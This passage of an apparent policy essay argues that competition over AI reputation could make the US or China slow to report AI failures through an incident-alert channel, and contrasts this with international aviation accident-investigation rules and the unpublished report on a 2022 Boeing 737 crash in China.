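The competitiveness argument could do the most damage on the last question. If China has been selling its AI as the reliable choice, the United States could use a Chinese alert to promote its own AI, and China could do the same with an American one. The more a country depends on its reputation for trustworthy AI, the more it loses by admitting a failure, so its officials will be tempted to wait until they are sure the problem is serious, when the warning may be useless. A promise to use alerts only for safety would reduce this temptation. Requiring reports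 of minor incidents would also help, because a single report would attract less attention.

Aviation has rules of this kind. Boeing and Airbus compete for nearly every large order, but under an international convention the country where an aircraft crashes investigates, and the country that built the aircraft has a right to take part. The investigation's stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The convention doesn't always work. American investigators helped with the inquiry into the crash of a Boeing 737 in southern China in March 2022, but three years later the Chinese authorities had not published a final report. Under the convention, a final report is due within a year if possible, so other countries could at least tell that this one was late. The public statements about the AI channel contain no such deadline.
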